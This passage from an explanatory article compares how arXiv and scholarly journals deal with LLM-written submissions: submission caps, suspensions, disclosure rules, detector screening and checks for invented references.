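Avasthi's strongest point is that arXiv blames a small group and then limits everyone. A targeted rule would need a way to identify that group. Until October, arXiv relied on moderators' discretion, which became harder to use as volume grew because a moderator had to notice the pattern and justify the restriction each time. A fixed limit requires no such judgement, and an honest author with a third paper usually waits only until the first of the next month.

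As an alternative, Avasthi proposes that submissions linked to raw data, code and version histories should move quickly while the rest wait for a closer look. This would suit experimental work, which produces such records anyway, much better than mathematics done on paper. Somebody would still have to check that the linked data are real. Avasthi also disputes that thin papers are a problem, since a single figure or a failed experiment can help another laboratory. AI makes this disagreement about the purpose of a preprint server more urgent.

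### What journals ask authors to declare

Journals have mostly relied on authors to disclose their use of AI. In 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors and publishers, stated that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. It also said that authors must explain which tool they used and how. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, took the same position that year. It asks authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper.

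Publishers differ on how much help an author can get before having to mention it:

| Publisher | What authors must declare | What they need not declare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Springer Nature | Use of an LLM, normally in the methods section | AI copy-editing of human text for readability, style and grammar |
| Elsevier | Use of generative AI in writing, in a separate statement before the references, with the tool's name and purpose | Basic checks of grammar, spelling and references |
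| *Science* journals | Use of AI, in the cover letter and the acknowledgements, with details such as prompts in the methods section | No general exemption for polishing |

Publishers wrote these rules in 2023 in response to the first wave of ChatGPT text, and have revised details since. *Science* began with the strictest policy, a ban on AI-generated text without the editors' permission, and replaced it with a disclosure requirement later that year.

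The Korean researcher would have to declare the translation at Elsevier or *Science*. It is less clear whether Springer Nature would require this, because a translation supplies every English word without improving the original text. An author who submits a rejected paper to another publisher may need to change the declaration.

Very few authors disclose AI use. In 2025 Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had a policy on AI, usually one that required disclosure. They then searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found disclosures in 76, or 0.1%. AI-influenced writing had grown about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

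Some of the papers that did not disclose LLM use broke no rule, because they appeared before their journal had a policy or contained only the kind of polishing that Springer Nature exempts. But Kobak and colleagues conservatively estimated that LLMs processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, more than a hundred times the disclosure rate. Exemptions can hardly explain a gap that large.

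Incentives explain much of the failure to declare AI use. Declaring heavy use invites closer scrutiny from the editor and perhaps a less favorable reading from the reviewers, while authors who say nothing usually face no check. The NeurIPS chairs tried to reverse this incentive by treating undeclared use more harshly than declared use, but that works only where someone compares the declaration with other evidence.

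### Journals that screen submissions

Some journals, including *PNAS Nexus*, now get such evidence from a detector. The American Association for Cancer Research, which publishes cancer journals, ran Pangram on its past submissions and reported in 2025 that 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024 contained text that an LLM had probably generated. Fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their use of AI, although the submission form required it.

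At a journal with 1,000 submissions a year, those figures would mean 230 flagged abstracts. If the flagged authors disclosed AI use at the same rate as the rest, more than 170 of these would have no declaration. Hardly any would have been written without AI. Nakajima and Mizuno measured a false-positive rate of one in 5,000 on PNAS abstracts, and at that rate the detector would wrongly flag about one abstract every five years. But an editor who rejected all the undeclared papers would lose about a sixth of the journal's submissions, including good studies whose authors used an LLM to polish their English.

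Instead of rejecting the papers, the editor can ask the 170 authors what they used and add a statement to the paper if they used an LLM. Honest authors lose only a few minutes, so a journal can tolerate many more doubtful flags than if it rejected people. Someone still has to write the letters and read the replies, and if an author denies using an LLM, the editor has only the detector's score to go on. Authors whose LLM is too new for the detector to recognise get no letter.

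### Errors and who pays for them

| Rule | Whom it can hurt unfairly | What gets past it | Who does the extra work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv's suspension | Authors with obscure references, and unwitting co-authors | AI text with real references | arXiv's staff and moderators |
| Peer review first | Authors of good unpublished surveys | Every other type of paper | Reviewers at journals and conferences |
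| Endorsement | Newcomers without contacts | Established authors | Endorsers |
| Monthly cap | Authors with several papers ready at once | Groups that share out submissions | Authors, who have to plan |
| Disclosure | Authors who admit AI use to a suspicious editor | Authors who stay silent | Authors, and editors who follow up |
| Detector screening | Authors who polished within the rules | Text from unfamiliar LLMs | Editors |

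The suspension is the only one of these rules that arXiv can apply to an individual on evidence the individual can refute. Wrongful suspensions should be rare if a person confirms each case, but each one does severe harm. Errors are far more common with the cap, which delays many papers that have nothing wrong with them, but a delay of a few weeks doesn't damage anyone's reputation. If arXiv had to choose which rule to tighten, the cap would be safer to apply mechanically, and extending the suspension to more people would require more staff.

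Journals can use reference checks either to repair papers or to punish authors. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check every submission before peer review, which would keep invented studies away from doctors who rely on the literature. If a journal returned the list of missing references and asked for corrections, a careless author would delete them and resubmit, and the paper would lose the clearest sign that nobody had checked the rest of it. An editor can avoid this by recording how many references were missing as well as correcting them. One missing reference out of 60 might deserve a query, while the surgery paper, with 18 missing out of 30, should never have reached a reviewer.
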